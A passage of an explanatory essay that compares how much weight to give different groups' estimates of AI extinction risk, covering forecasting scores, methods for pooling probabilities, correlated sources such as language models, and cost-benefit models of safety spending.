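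A more basic problem is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting a shared mistake. If FRI had used it for the olympiad question, a superforecaster who knew that the others would answer about 2% could have scored very well while being as wrong as they were.

The link between high scores and low estimates may also be partly a result of the scoring method. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and most XPT participants gave AI extinction a low probability. Someone who put the risk at 20% and expected others to be nearly as worried would miss the superforecasters' median by almost 20 percentage points, while someone who put it at 0.01% and made the same mistake would miss by less than half a point. If the scoring measures errors in percentage points, people with very low estimates will seem better at predicting others' opinions even if they have no special insight into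 AI.

In the XPT, forecasters with high reciprocal scores tended to give low risk estimates, but those who were accurate on the resolved questions did not, even though earlier evidence had linked reciprocal scores to short-range accuracy. At least one of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to who is right about extinction, and only accuracy on the resolved questions has been checked against events.

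### From two years to 2100

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. The argument for trusting their longer-range forecasts is that they have habits that should help with any forecast and that specialists often lack. They look for comparable past events, consider opposing views and avoid overreacting to dramatic news.

But the habits also depend on past cases and feedback. A superforecaster can begin a question about an election with the results of earlier elections, and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no such record and get no feedback. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of AI forecasting in general, so it applies to every group here.

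A strong forecasting record doesn't always go with a low estimate of AI risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noted that Scott Alexander had singled out the forecasting group Samotsvety, the site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford for strong performance in his contests. All three gave higher estimates than the typical superforecaster. As the commenter admitted, this is a tiny sample, and the three belong to overlapping communities that may have influenced one another.

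More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, when FRI can check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

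## How much weight should each group's estimate get?

No group has a track record of forecasting extinction, and accuracy on shorter-term questions does not favour one group's view of the long-term risk. Giving one group's estimate more weight therefore has to rest on indirect signs of reliability. Those signs are strongest for the XPT's two groups, but neither is reliable enough to settle the question.

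### Tests for each group

A group's estimate deserves more weight if its members have relevant knowledge or forecasting skill that you lack. Knowledge is relevant if it bears on a step between today's AI and extinction. Skilled forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Time spent on the question also matters, because quick answers are often loose round numbers. So does independence, because ten people who rely on the same book provide little more evidence than one. A group's median can also mislead if people joined because of a view they already held, or if they gain from stating it.

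| Group | Relevant knowledge | Calibration | Time spent | Independence | Selection and motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | How AI systems work | Dates for AI milestones moved by decades | Minutes | Fairly high | Little selection for worry |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | Broad, but thin on AI | Good over a year or two | Months, across many topics | Moderate, as many know one another | Little |
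| AI experts (XPT) | AI and its dangers | Better than superforecasters on AI progress | Months, across many topics | Moderate | Some selection for worry |
| AI safety researchers | Arguments about controlling AI | Not measured | Often years | Low | Strong selection for worry |
| Frontier company staff | Unreleased systems | Leaders' predictions are often too vague to grade | Varies | Low | Financial motives in both directions |
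| General public | Little | Poor in the XPT | Seconds or minutes | Moderate | Little, in a good poll |

No group does well on every test, partly because the tests conflict. People rarely spend years studying a danger they consider absurd, so groups that have studied AI extinction risk for a long time usually leave out those who dismissed it from the start. Groups with little selection of this kind consist mostly of people who have barely thought about the risk.

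### Whether building AI is the right expertise

For AI to cause human extinction, it has to become powerful enough, it has to act against human interests (or serve someone who does), people have to fail to stop it, and it has to be able to kill everyone. Building AI systems teaches people a lot about how powerful AI could become and something about whether it would act against human interests. It gives them no special insight into whether people would stop it, which depends on governments, competition and public opinion.

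The chance of the whole chain can't be higher than the chance of its least likely step. Technical knowledge alone can therefore justify a low estimate of extinction, since a researcher who had good reason to give the first step a 2% chance could cap the total at 2%. A high estimate requires more than technical knowledge, because even a researcher who was certain of the first step would still have to judge how likely the other three are.

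Machine learning researchers have not set such a cap, since they expect machines to outperform people at every task within decades. Their 10% estimate must therefore depend heavily on judgements about politics and human behaviour, where they have no obvious advantage. AI Digest's forecasters were nearly right about several benchmarks for 2025 but badly wrong about company revenue and public concern, which shows how separate technical judgement is from judgement about people.

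### The case for superforecasters

The argument for giving superforecasters more weight is that they have a general forecasting skill that specialists lack. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distrust all estimates of AI extinction risk, but they would choose superforecasters over AI experts if they had to rely on one group. They cite research in which specialists forecast less accurately than people trained to combine diverse information and correct for their own biases. They add that this training doesn't help when there is little evidence.

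They also argue that nobody can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of a huge set of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events that are less likely than that, so their average scores are almost equal. If ε is the 1% floor, the expected difference per forecast under the logarithmic score is roughly ε², or 0.0001. Random variation in the average of N scores is about √(0.1 ÷ N), which becomes much smaller than 0.0001 only when N reaches about 1 ÷ ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, the required number of forecasts is about a trillion.

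These numbers are so large because 99 of every 100 events in the example do not help distinguish the two forecasters. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but passing it would not show that the skill carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' estimates are too high. They point out that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and that the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% infinitely, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the high end of their range. Neither point fits the XPT superforecasters well. Only 9% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, and FRI did not use the logarithmic score for extinction by 2100. Some of them answered exactly zero. Their 0.38% estimate could be too high, but these arguments don't show that it is.

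### The case for people who have studied the risk

People who have worked on AI risk for years know more of the arguments and objections than forecasters who also had to think about pandemics and nuclear war. The main reason to discount their estimates is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Narayanan and Kapoor add that giving a high estimate seems to have become a way for people in the field to show commitment to the cause. If they are right, the estimates partly reflect loyalty, though they offer no measurement of this.

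Anyone who defers to specialists must also decide which ones to believe, since the Summit's attendees gave answers from 5% to 95%. The specialists' arguments are more useful than their median estimate, because an outsider can examine an argument without trusting the person who makes it. For someone who understands the arguments, a specialist's estimate adds only what the specialist knows but has not put into words. That knowledge could still be valuable, as a doctor's hunch is, but doctors develop their hunches by seeing how earlier patients fared, and AI specialists have no past extinctions from AI to learn from.

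### The case for the broad sample

The best reason to rely on machine learning researchers is that, of the expert groups, they are the least selected for an interest in AI risk. AI Impacts checked whether respondents with a strong interest in AI risk had produced the 5% median in its 2023 survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Some differences in participation would make the survey understate concern. For example, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

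This is good evidence that the survey describes opinion in the field reasonably well, but that opinion may still be a poor forecast. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same median as everyone else, that median may just be the number that comes to mind. Researchers are also a biased sample of educated people. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, many chose the field because they believed AI could change the world, and people who believe that will find it easier to imagine AI changing it for the worse.

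For extinction by 2100, the XPT medians deserve the most weight, because participants worked from a precise definition, had months to think and had to answer people who disagreed with them. The XPT's AI experts knew more about AI, but its superforecasters were a larger and less selected group, so there is no strong reason to favour either. The machine learning researchers' median is a weaker forecast but much better evidence that concern is common in the field. The safety researchers' median should get about as much weight as that of FRI's sceptics, because both groups were well informed but selected for opposing views.

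Individual estimates from company staff deserve little weight as forecasts, although what they reveal about unreleased systems could be very important. The public's 15% estimate deserves almost no weight as a forecast. But the public's views matter because everyone would bear the risk, and a democratic government needs the public's consent to accept it or to pay for reducing it.

### The case against using any of these numbers

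Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. The second is to combine records with a physical model, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. The third is personal judgement, which people can come to trust if the forecaster has a record of success.

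They argue that AI extinction fails on all three counts. None of the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. There is no reliable model either, so the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they vary widely. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

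Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. For example, restrictions on releasing AI models openly would burden companies and researchers who may see no danger. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

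One commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The commenter added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable if building AI affects only the people who choose to take part. But if AI has a real chance of killing everyone else, its developers also owe the public a justification.

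Another commenter argued that a single probability of doom mixes the danger with guesses about how people will respond to it, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. An asteroid has some chance of hitting the Earth if people do nothing, which gives a clear baseline for judging a plan to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist if people did nothing. Companies also try to make AI controllable simply because customers want products that work, so nobody can say what "no effort at safety" would look like.

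Conditional estimates are a partial remedy. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular decision would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast differs under different policies. They also compare AI with military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. The comparison is useful, but planners still need at least a rough idea of the probability. They can't prepare for everything, and they wouldn't spend as much on a one-in-a-billion danger as on a one-in-twenty danger.

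The case against precise numbers is convincing, but it doesn't justify ignoring the estimates altogether. Anyone who rejects a costly policy because the risk is too speculative is also assuming that the risk is below some level. Stating that level as a number at least lets other people challenge it.

### Combining the estimates

Someone who trusts several groups might want to pool their estimates into one. Take 0.38% from superforecasters, 10% from machine learning researchers and 25% from safety researchers. The arithmetic mean is

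(0.38% + 10% + 25%) ÷ 3 ≈ 11.8%.

The other common method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.0038 ÷ 0.9962 ≈ 0.00381, 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111 and 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.333. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

∛(0.00381 × 0.111 × 0.333) ≈ 0.052.

Odds of 0.052 correspond to a probability of 0.052 ÷ 1.052, or about 5%. With the same three estimates, one rule gives a result more than twice as high as the other.

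A very low estimate affects the geometric mean of the odds much more than the arithmetic mean. If the superforecasters' estimate were a hundred times lower, at 0.0038%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change (11.7%), but the geometric mean would fall to about 1.1%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one source is right and you don't know which. It also points out that the geometric rule can give inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric rule gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

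The geometric rule is more attractive when an extreme estimate probably comes from better information. One commenter on the post simulated experts who followed the same stream of news but stopped at different times. Those who stopped later tended to give more extreme probabilities and were closer to the truth, so the geometric rule did better. Another commenter imagined nine people putting your chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one confused person putting it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket seem worth buying.

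Which rule suits AI extinction depends on why superforecasters gave such low numbers, so choosing one reopens the disagreement that pooling was supposed to resolve. If they noticed something the other groups missed, the geometric rule is better. If they failed to take the technology seriously, the arithmetic mean is better because it limits how far their low numbers pull down the pooled estimate.

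Other ways of handling the uncertainty give even lower results. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when people combine several conditional probabilities that are each uncertain by orders of magnitude. He calculates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI to be about 1.6%.

The three groups' questions differed in outcome, deadline and cause, so neither 11.8% nor 5.0% is an estimate of any particular event. The example shows how pooling works, but neither figure should be quoted as a risk of extinction.

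### When agreement is only repetition

Both rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong when sources have independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a claim that starts at 50%. Two experts each find separate evidence against it and lower their estimates to 25%, so each piece of evidence counts three to one against the claim. Together the two pieces count nine to one, so the combined estimate should be 10%. If both experts read the same evidence, the combined estimate should stay at 25%.

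AI models are a clear example of a group whose members agree but are not independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 241 models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the machine learning researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. If the models' answers were independent judgements, the random error in their average would be only about 0.3 percentage points, about half the error in the researchers' average, even though more than five times as many researchers answered.

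But the models are trained on overlapping human writing, which includes the published surveys. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' estimates can't all come from the machine learning researchers' newest median, because half the models were released before 5 March 2026 and AI Impacts didn't publish that median until September. Similar figures could have come from earlier surveys and the many public statements that mention 10%.

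A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent sources. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. The real correlation is unknown, but adding the models to a pool of human estimates would mostly count the human estimates twice.

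Kauk found that newer models agreed more closely but did not give higher estimates, and that more expensive models tended to give higher ones. The expensive models' higher estimates might reflect better judgement, but these models might also have absorbed more writing by people worried about AI.

People also copy one another. Safety researchers read the same authors, and many superforecasters discuss their forecasts with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's published medians could anchor forecasts in later tournaments, especially if organisers again reward participants for predicting one another's answers. Another median near 0.38% in a future tournament would therefore be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

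### Whether the difference between 1% and 10% matters

Many decisions may not require knowing which group is right. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much a society should spend if it cares only about people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person.

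The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes that a one-time extinction risk is about ten years away and that spending could eliminate half of it. The figures for 0.2%, 0.38% and 10% come from solving his equation at those levels of risk, with everything else unchanged.

| Extinction risk over the next ten years | Best spending per year, as a share of national output |
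|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nothing |
| 0.38% | About 5% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | About 40% |

At both 1% and 10%, the model's recommended spending on AI safety is far more than any government is likely to spend, so the practical advice is the same. The important threshold is about 0.24%, below which the recommended spending is zero. The XPT's two groups fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Superforecasters put the risk at only 0.03% by 2050. The AI experts' figures imply a risk of roughly 0.5% per decade after 2030, at which the recommended spending is about 8% of output.

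These results depend on the untested assumption that spending can remove much of the risk. When Jones varied his assumptions, spending at least 1% of output was still worthwhile in most cases, but not when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A government might therefore learn more by studying which safety measures work than by running another survey of risk estimates.

Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special importance to future generations. This avoids one of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries, that people will treat extinction as an almost infinite loss and let any tiny probability override everything else. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection still applies. They accept that even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, so they don't want governments to act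 on a 1% estimate that nobody can justify.

The exact number matters more for decisions about whether to build advanced AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a government acting for everyone's welfare might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour unless the extinction risk can be reduced to zero. That result depends on assuming that extra wealth eventually adds very little to people's well-being. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live much longer.

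Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk of extinction but cost each person the equivalent of $200,000 in lost income and delayed cures. If a life is valued at $10 million, the pause breaks even at a 4% risk of extinction, since 0.5 × 4% × $10 million = $200,000. Someone who put the risk at 1% should oppose the pause, and someone who put it at 10% should support it.
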